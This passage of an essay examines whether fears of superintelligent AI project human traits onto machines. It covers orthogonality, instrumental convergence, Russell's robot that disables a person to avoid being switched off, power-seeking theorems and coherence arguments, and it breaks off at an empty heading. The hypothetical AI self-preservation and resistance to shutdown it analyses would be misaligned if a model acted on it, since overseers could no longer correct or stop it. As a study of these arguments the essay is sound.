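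Bostrom adds that an AI could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The map of possible minds is a good answer to the argument that a machine must have human motives because it is intelligent, since that argument fails if other kinds of mind are possible. But the map contains no probabilities, so we can't infer from its size which kind of mind engineers will build. Its size gives no more support to the prediction that a machine will be alien than to the prediction that it will be like us. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet nobody expects the next book they open to be gibberish, because they know something about how books come to exist.

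Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he writes that this enormous space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". It rules out reasoning from the word "intelligence" alone, but not from how somebody built the machine. Bostrom is more careful. He says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although these could become corrupted along the way. Competent designers might also give a machine a goal of their choosing, and we could then predict its behaviour from that goal. He also notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build.

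However, Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values. This is a claim about engineering, and the map is not evidence for it. The claim was more plausible in 2012, when he could imagine programmers writing a goal directly into the machine, than it is for systems that learn from human text.

How different two minds are also depends on what one measures. Bostrom compares the two brains by their anatomy, and concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect how a brain functions. Two minds might also have almost nothing in common internally and still behave alike.

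### A superintelligence that would discover morality

For several years Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out what was morally right and then do it. Bostrom disagreed with him on the Extropians' email list in December 1998. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that programmers should make an AI look for correct answers instead of giving it their own values, which might be wrong. He imagined a machine whose definition of "human" was so rigid that it kept people alive forever and forbade them even to relieve their boredom. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure the machine was kind to us.

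Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He wrote that a superintelligence could certainly work out what people mean by "good", but that its designers would still have to give it a strong desire to act accordingly. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause that let people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He said he would give special weight to human survival "simply because we want to survive", even if doing so were slightly immoral.

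Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. Until then he had reasoned that if anything is right, a superintelligence will do it, and if nothing is right, nobody has grounds for complaint. Then he realized that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning, probably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky took this for a small gap in a sound theory and set out to design a fallback morality. The work forced him to think about morality in terms a programmer could use, and he gradually lost confidence in the theory. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his final break with it to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realized it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to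 run.

Yudkowsky's own account suggests that the belief was itself a projection. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he explains that he had used his intelligence to construct his code of ethics, so it seemed obvious to him that much greater intelligence would bring much greater morality. He ascribed this trait to the machine because he saw it in himself. This is better evidence of projection than critics usually have, though it comes from his memory of events about ten years earlier. The same essay also suggests another cause. His parents had played down intelligence, and he reacted by overvaluing it. He came to believe all sorts of good things about it, including that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence.

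This history counts against explaining Yudkowsky's fear of AI as projection, because the projection he admits to made him hopeful, and he became afraid when he gave it up. He could still be projecting in other ways. He published his chapter against anthropomorphism in 2001, a year before he fully abandoned that projection.

Yudkowsky later put the correction in philosophical terms. Caplan (2016), an economist who was debating AI risk with him, quotes a list of Yudkowsky's claims that includes "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but wrongly assumed that the other claims in that item meant roughly the same thing. The difference matters because, in Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis, the danger would remain even if moral facts motivated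 every fully rational being. On his account, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. A sceptic would have to show that no machine could be that capable without the faculty.

### Kasparov's mistake

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, published in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares say they reject both anthropomorphic and mechanomorphic arguments, even those "for our side". One anthropomorphic argument is that AIs will turn on humanity because we have made them work hard without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes people vengeful or concerned with fairness. Another argument is that an AI will blindly carry on with a task until it destroys us, never knowing that we wanted something else. They regard this as mechanomorphic because a capable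 AI would know exactly what we meant, and they worry instead that it wouldn't care.

The two mistakes can occur together. The machines in *The Matrix* are cold and logical because they are machines, but they are also disgusted by human emotion, and disgust is an emotional reaction.

Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 he told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought winning required intuition and imagination, which no program could have. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, in what Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He lost that game, won the match, and decided he had a few years left. He lost the rematch in 1997.

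Deep Blue had no intuition about chess positions. It evaluated the board fairly crudely and looked ahead through an enormous number of moves, yet some of the moves it found looked inspired. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Kasparov had imagined a human player without intuition, who would play badly. They call his mistake "only anthropomorphism with an extra step", since he still assumed that a mind must work like ours to work at all. They concede that he was partly right, because today's best chess programs are stronger for combining search with neural networks that evaluate positions at a glance.

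The Deep Blue example shows that a machine can match human ability by other means, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because IBM's engineers chose Deep Blue's goal and it never pursued another. An unpaid AI might still behave resentfully if it had learned from human complaints about unpaid work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky advise looking at how people made the machine and how it behaves, and in this case following that advice could weaken their argument.

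### The counter-charge against sceptics

People who doubt that AI is dangerous can make the same mistake as Kasparov. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such doubts by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), includes a category called "negative anthropocentricism" for sceptics who reserve certain qualities for human beings. Someone could be accused of this if they say that a machine could never really plan or understand, but cannot name anything it would fail to do as a result.

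That is a charge of anthropocentrism, not projection. Sceptics who say a superintelligence would be too wise to waste the universe on paperclips are more likely to be projecting human traits onto it. Yudkowsky made much the same inference in the 1990s, and they may be making it for the same reason.

The survey can't establish how common either mistake is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the sceptics' arguments by type of mistaken thinking, so they assume from the start that the arguments are mistaken. They also promise to implicitly reveal the sceptics' motivations, but later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

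### Whether they keep to their own rule

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly follow their own advice to avoid anthropomorphism. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had written that most advanced AIs would have "basic drives", such as self-preservation. Bostrom avoids even the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that one feels and struggles to resist. He observes that nobody says people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them get many other things they want.

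One of Bostrom's arguments from 2003 uses a human example. To explain why a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, he says that a true friend wants to go on caring about you. Yet Yudkowsky had argued two years earlier that friendship which outlasts its usefulness is an evolved human trait, and that programmers would have to put it into a machine deliberately. The example probably makes the argument more persuasive than it should be. But it only illustrates Bostrom's general argument, which does not depend on it and also explains why a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal.

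A more serious lapse comes at the end of Yudkowsky's own chapter against anthropomorphism, where he tells programmers that the only way to learn how to create a Friendly AI is "to try and become a Friendly AI yourself". He reasons that we can check only our own decisions from the inside, so a programmer must reach a decision herself to be sure that a mind would reach it. He predicts that a programmer who had got rid of most of her adversarial attitude towards the AI should come to precisely the same conclusions as a Friendly AI of equal intelligence. He thinks she could explain to the young AI why it should help build safeguards against its own failure, and that it should agree.

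This method has the programmer predict a machine by imagining herself in its place, which Yudkowsky's later chapter says works only for other people. He anticipated this objection, writing that his approach "isn't a license for anthropomorphism" because programmers must first learn to think in a nonhuman way. He could also reply that the machine would resemble her by design, since her task is to copy into it whatever leads people to wish for good things. But she can't learn by examining her own mind whether the copying has worked or, if it hasn't, what quite different conclusions the machine may reach.

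Like his belief that a superintelligence would be moral, this lapse made the machine seem safer than the evidence justified. Most critics suspect the opposite mistake, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the machine seem too dangerous by giving it a human desire for resources and control. Yudkowsky's arguments about revenge and selfishness do not settle whether those critics are right.

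## Whether seeking power is a human trait or follows from having goals

Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a superintelligence would be vengeful or selfish, but the one they describe still gathers resources, resists shutdown and gets rid of anyone who might stop it. Many critics think it behaves like an ambitious man. The best-known version of this criticism comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote on the website Edge that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). If Pinker is right, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have projected human traits onto machines after warning others not to.

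### The case from evolution

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, with the goal itself coming from somewhere else. Natural selection, a competitive process, produced human intelligence, so in people the ability to reason comes with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources. A machine without that history would not have this wish unless somebody built it in. Pinker thinks that people who expect such a machine to take over have mistaken a circuit in the brain of one primate species for the nature of intelligence.

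Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made much the same case that year in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compared humans with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They suggested that we might not associate intelligence with dominance if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which makes their argument a charge of projection in the strict sense.

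The comparison is good evidence against inferring a wish to dominate just from intelligence, but it is not evidence that a machine without that wish would leave us alone. According to the article's subtitle, AI never needed to evolve and therefore has no survival instinct. AI researcher Alexander Turner objects in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that this doesn't follow, because evolution may not be the only thing that can produce a survival instinct.

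Like Yudkowsky in 2001, supporters of the argument from evolution make an exception for machines that people breed in competition. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* warns against projecting "our own Darwinian demons" onto machines, but advises people not to let AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, three scientists quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), think AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

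### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom replies to this charge with the two theses he named in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. "More or less" allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that could not hold a very complicated goal in memory. A machine also doesn't really have a goal unless the goal is connected to whatever makes its decisions. And a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

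The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs motivate people, a strong enough desire could override them. Bostrom also does not claim that every goal is reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and skill at planning makes an agent powerful.

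The other thesis is instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such means, each with exceptions. Omohundro's "basic drives", which he defined in 2008 as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", rest on the same idea.

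| Means | Why it helps with most goals | Exceptions Bostrom allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A machine that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The goal may not extend into the future; software with copies may not need any particular one |
| Keeping its final goal | A machine that still has the goal will still work for it | It may change its goal to win others' trust, or to save memory |
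| Greater intelligence | Better thinking leads to better decisions | Good advice from others may be cheaper |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Developing and learning to use it may cost too much |
| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Gathering them may be expensive, or rivals may already have them |

His example of an animal that does without intelligence is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

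Philosophers have disputed parts of the list and the reasoning behind it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom needs an account of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. But none of the five reasons mentions pride, fear or rivalry for its own sake, and Bostrom distinguishes human motives for gathering wealth from a machine's. He says people gather far more than they need largely to gain status, mates and friends, but he doesn't infer from this that a machine with no social life would stop at a modest amount.

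Bostrom argues that resources would become very easy to acquire. A machine that could build a self-copying space probe could colonise much of the universe by launching just one. Even if the machine cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter to build defences there and computers for planning.

He makes the same argument about a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly and gather more resources for further checks. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. The last condition is important because a machine that put even a small value on leaving other people's property alone might stop after the first few checks.

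### Grba's reading of Bostrom

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba attributes a different argument to Bostrom. He describes scenarios that assume any intelligent actor will inevitably tend to dominate and exploit, on the ground that natural selection shaped humans and other animals to use intelligence this way, and he gives Bostrom's 2014 book as his example. But the book's convergence thesis, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in a paper on the same subject, is about what "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" would be likely to do. This is weaker than claiming that all of them inevitably would. The thesis rests on the usefulness of certain means, not on evolution. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom also writes that valuing one's own survival for its own sake "is not a necessary feature of artificial agents".

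Grba is more accurate about the claim's scope, because Bostrom introduces it in 2012 as applying to "almost any intelligent agent" before he states it more carefully. Grba also objects that software with a predefined goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom would agree, because in his account domination is only ever a means. Grba recognises this kind of argument when he discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose scenarios, he says, do not depend on an intrinsic will to power. Bostrom's scenarios do not depend on one either.

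### The premise Pinker rejects

Pinker's statement that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He also addresses a version of the fear that doesn't assume the AI wants to dominate. In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town because it doesn't care who drowns. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet too stupid to understand what people had meant. He says engineers could not forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because "it *is* intelligence", and he says the same of the ability to work out what a speaker intends.

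Pinker thinks that intelligence includes balancing an assigned goal against the other things people want, whereas Bostrom thinks it includes only skill at achieving whatever goals the machine already has. A machine whose only goal is to maintain the water level has no conflict between goals to resolve. It may fully understand that the townspeople would object, and treat their objection as another obstacle to plan around.

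Pinker's own distinction supports Bostrom here. Understanding a wish is part of being smart, but acting on it requires wanting to. A good con man, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well. Pinker's better argument, in the same essay, is that engineers design technology to satisfy many conditions and test it before use, so they would not put a machine with a single untested goal in charge of a dam. This claim about engineers may be true, and it addresses Bostrom's premise that good goals are hard to specify. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on whether testing could catch a machine that behaves well only while it is weak.

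### Fetching the coffee

Russell's short version of the argument is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the September 2019 online discussion in which he defended it, below LeCun's post about the Scientific American article. In Russell's toy model, a robot has no hatred, emotions or survival instinct, and it gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

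Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses. If the designers add a penalty for pressing, the robot will leave the button alone once the penalty exceeds 0.01, a hundredth of the coffee's value. So Russell is right that the robot doesn't need a human drive to attack someone, and LeCun is right that in this case a very small safeguard would prevent the attack.

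LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way of adding new safeguards. If all that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build another machine just to stop it. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes.

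Russell answered that people leave them out all the time. He said LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into a machine's objective, and that companies have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

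Zador questioned whether killing people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He argued that a robot powerful enough to withstand that could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Zador has a good objection to the prediction that a machine would kill everybody, but in making it he concedes that a machine might escape human control.

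LeCun also claimed that goals an agent adopts only as means influence its behaviour much less than goals built into it. As evidence, he pointed out that orangutans don't try to dominate. Bostrom's account explains this just as well. How strong a reason an agent has to pursue a means depends on how much its final goal requires it, and an animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others. People destroy orangutans' forests to grow palm oil, which requires no urge to dominate orangutans.

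However, Russell went too far when he told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A machine whose goal was to switch itself off would have no such reason, and neither would LeCun's robot after it delivered the coffee. Gallow gives a similar example about resources in *Instrumental Divergence*. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

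The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can close the gap between a machine's goals and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take even a 0.1 per cent risk with human survival.

### One outcome against three

A defender of Bostrom might say that self-preservation is useful for most goals, even if not for all. To see what "most" could mean, suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with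 probability 3/4. If staying on let the machine choose among 999 outcomes, the probability that staying on is best would be 99.9 per cent.

The superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe would usually try to stay on because that would help it achieve most of the goals it might have, not because it fears death or enjoys power.

Now suppose that developers train their machines to value shutdown, and that the training works nine times out of ten. When it works, a machine values shutdown above every other outcome. When it fails, the values are random as before. A machine will then stay on only if its training has failed and one of the other three outcomes is also the best, which has a probability of

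1/10 × 3/4 = 7.5 per cent.

The result has reversed, although the machine's options and intelligence are unchanged. With 999 outcomes beyond staying on, the probability rises only to about 10 per cent.

Neither number is reassuring if a single machine could cause a catastrophe. The example also makes the developers' job look too easy. A machine that valued shutdown above everything would switch itself off at once, so real developers need one that works hard but accepts shutdown when asked, which is harder to specify. But once training has some influence on what machines value, the risk depends mostly on how often training fails, and much less on how many things a machine could do if it stayed on.

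### The theorem

The best-known mathematical result about instrumental convergence generalises the first half of this example. It appears in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to settle whether the worry about power-seeking machines was just anthropomorphism. They cite Pinker, LeCun and Zador among those who had raised that possibility.

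Their model has a finite number of states and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward it finds there. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better one.

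Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. In the example above, four values can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Suppose one action leads to copies of all the options a second action leads to, and perhaps to others as well. They prove that the second action is never optimal in more of the arrangements than the first, provided that the two sets of options are suitably separate.

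"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the result to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. The agent can never leave shutdown, and it could usually end up in many other states instead, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, the game stops in a single final state when a ghost catches the player, but a living player can reach thousands of other patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive optimal, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

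So a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the structure of a situation, without any human psychology. This is a real answer to Pinker's charge. But Turner and colleagues did not prove that machines would take over. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

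### What the theorem leaves open

The second half of the example shows the theorem's main limitation, which is that it can be true of a group of machines and still predict their behaviour very poorly. The theorem also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, so it covers machines whose training usually makes them value shutdown. Reshuffling gives four versions of that training, which favour shutdown, A, B and C respectively. In the last three, machines stay on 97.5 per cent of the time. Staying on is therefore more likely than shutdown in three of the four versions, even though the machines that the developers actually built stay on only 7.5 per cent of the time.

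Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. So even on their account, the probability that a real machine will seek power depends on how likely each arrangement is in practice, which the theorem doesn't cover.

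The philosopher David Thorstad makes this the centre of his criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. But he isn't just lucky not to be a robber, because his genes, upbringing and moral education made the swapped values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways of assigning values that favour crime, but hardly increases the chance that he would become a criminal. Thorstad expects the same of a machine that learns reasonably well from reasonably good training. He and Bostrom disagree about whether machines do learn values that well.

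Thorstad also doubts that counting outcomes makes sense. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a place the machine can never leave but where it can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the example above, Dreamland might contain nine states, compared with three that the machine can reach by staying on. The best of the twelve states would then have a 9/12 chance of being in Dreamland, so three quarters of random machines would choose to go there. If that is right, people have an easy way to make machines safe. If it is wrong, presumably because a clever machine would see that all nine states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what machines would do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which seems more plausible, but it also counts against the original argument about shutdown.

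Thorstad's other objection is that people conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. "Power" in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales.

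### Random desires and human assumptions

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires are random. He proves that in a one-off decision, such a machine is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. He concludes that nobody should think it more likely than not that the machine will choose to protect its own survival or acquire resources.

This is compatible with the probability of 3/4. Each of the three plans, such as "stay on and bring about A", is as likely as not to be better than shutdown. Staying on has an advantage because the machine can choose the best of the three. If chance decided between A, B and C with equal probabilities, then on Gallow's assumptions staying on would be better than shutdown only half the time. The advantage therefore depends on how much control the machine would have after it stayed on.

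Gallow agrees that Sia would be somewhat biased towards acts that give her more choices later. But he does not think this amounts to a bias towards survival or power, because he also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and the future may be harder to predict with Sia in it if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent. In a reply to one critic, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision the critic had described. He also suggested that the best way to challenge his argument was to question his assumption about how likely various desires are, and asked what people would put in its place.

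Gallow also finds a human assumption in the case for convergence. Some people had told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost, so it would be more willing to do so than people are. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. He warns against "projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence". Bostrom's space probes would take little material and energy, but a machine that hated to interrupt its calculation of pi might still count launching one as a high cost. This charge of projection is more precise than Pinker's because it identifies the step where the human desire enters the argument. Bostrom could reply that few goals would make a machine object to launching a probe, but that would again be a claim about how likely different goals are.

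Turner has since criticised a different assumption in a note added to his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He had treated a reward function as though it specified the goal of the machine trained with it, which he now calls a misconception. He says that in many cases a reward works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the machine. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee need not end up with the goal of getting rewards, or even of fetching coffee. This makes his theorem harder to use for prediction, because the theorem counts reward functions rather than the goals that machines will end up with.

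### From an incentive to a prediction

The critics have not entirely refuted the idea that seeking power follows from having goals. Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses whatever has the best average result, judged by its own goals, and he treats those goals as random. If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to prefer the first. Survival is roughly such a choice, because a machine that stays on could usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had shut down. It therefore gives up little by surviving and may gain a lot. Tarsney also shows that if a choice expands what the agent can do in every direction, nearly any such agent would accept at least a small risk to get it.

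But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry most about this case, though Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a related argument against Gallow, concedes that without a measure of its strength, such a tendency is "an incentive, not a prediction".

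The alpha-male charge therefore fails against Bostrom's actual argument. A machine has a reason to resist shutdown or gather resources if doing so would serve its goals and it chooses means to those goals effectively. It doesn't need testosterone, ambition or a will to power. Whether an AI has to be this kind of agent is a separate question. Nearly all people would likewise find more power useful, but most don't rob banks, because they care about other things as well.

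The dangerous machine Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe cares too little about the other things that restrain most people from seeking power. If their description is wrong, the mistake may be that they assumed too quickly that the machine would lack human restraint, rather than that they gave it human ambition.

Whether a superintelligence would have that restraint depends on which goals training produces, and arguments about goals in general can't settle that. Thorstad is optimistic because language models understand ordinary morality well. He told GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this mainly shows that the model knew what a decent person would say, which by Pinker's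 own distinction is not the same as wanting to act on it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) says that criticisms such as Gallow's "change the empirical burden" and, like other recent research, tests actual language models for signs of the behaviour that Bostrom predicted.

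## Whether a superintelligence must be one agent with stable goals

A machine has a reason to seek power only if it is an agent, meaning something that has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. The superintelligence in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's best-known examples is a single agent that lasts through time, keeps the same goals and plans far ahead. Even without emotions, it resembles a human, or at least the rational person in economics textbooks.

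Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made this charge in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report that Bostrom's own institute published. He observes that researchers who model AI as a rational agent leave out human values and limits but keep the mind's role of guiding decisions, so whatever they imagine making the machine's decisions fills "an inherently mind-shaped slot". Bostrom had warned that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler replies that the same is true of all minds within the larger space of intelligent systems.

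He thinks many people apply assumptions from biology to AI without noticing. They expect an AI to be an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience, improves by changing itself and pursues goals in the wider world. Animals have to live roughly like this, but software doesn't. Engineers can train a system on data from many sources, copy it, and run it only when somebody needs it.

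The charge fits the famous examples better than it fits Bostrom's work as a whole. His 2014 book also discusses superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects, machines that only answer questions, and futures in which several powerful systems compete. But the argument for catastrophe is strongest when there is one agent with one lasting goal. Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently capable machine would look like a rational agent whatever its origins.

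### The money pump

The argument starts with an agent whose preferences are circular. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It begins with A and 10 in cash.

| Trade | Holds afterwards | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| Pays 1 to swap A for C | C | 9 |
| Pays 1 to swap C for B | B | 8 |
| Pays 1 to swap B for A | A | 7 |

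After three swaps the agent has what it started with but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a corrupt dean takes $60 from a new professor by offering the same three contracts in a circle. Yudkowsky tells the story with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls the agent's behaviour a "dominated strategy" because another strategy, refusing to trade, would certainly have left it better off.

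He then extends the idea to trade-offs. A hospital administrator with a fixed budget cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could save more people by moving the money. To avoid all such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind, at least when the options cost little compared with his budget.

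Yudkowsky thinks similar reasoning applies to uncertain outcomes. An agent that never wastes anything it wants will behave as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The argument does not determine which outcomes the agent values. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that people could not spot a superintelligence's remaining mistakes, so it might make sense to treat it as coherent.

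This argument is a better reason to use the rational-agent model than familiarity with human beings. People are often incoherent, and many dislike the comparisons that coherence requires. Yudkowsky cites an experiment from 2000 in which most participants were angry with the administrator for even considering spending the $1 million on something else. If the argument works, a superintelligence would be closer to the economist's rational person than any actual person is.

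### Coherence without a goal

The AI researcher Rohin Shah doesn't think the argument shows that an intelligent machine must have goals. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. His example is a robot that constantly twitches. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

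*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible score on this measure at every moment by twitching. No one can exploit it either, because it wants nothing that it could trade for. So even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise some utility function, we could not infer that it would plan, gather resources or resist shutdown.

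The same trick can make the circular trader look rational. If it values the trading itself, it has spent 3 on something it enjoys. We can rule this out by saying that only its final holdings matter, but that assumes the agent cares about how things turn out, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but what people would build doesn't affect his argument, which is only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals.

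Defenders of the coherence argument can accept this and appeal to training. If developers score an AI on its results, they will penalise one that loses money by trading in circles, much as natural selection selected against animals that wasted energy. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that these arguments do give some reason to expect goal-directed AI. It is more plausible that there is some pressure towards goal-directedness than that a superintelligence must be goal-directed, but the strength of that pressure depends on what the training rewards. Shah has since written that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, though he doesn't think a theorem about utility is the reason.

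### Preferences with gaps

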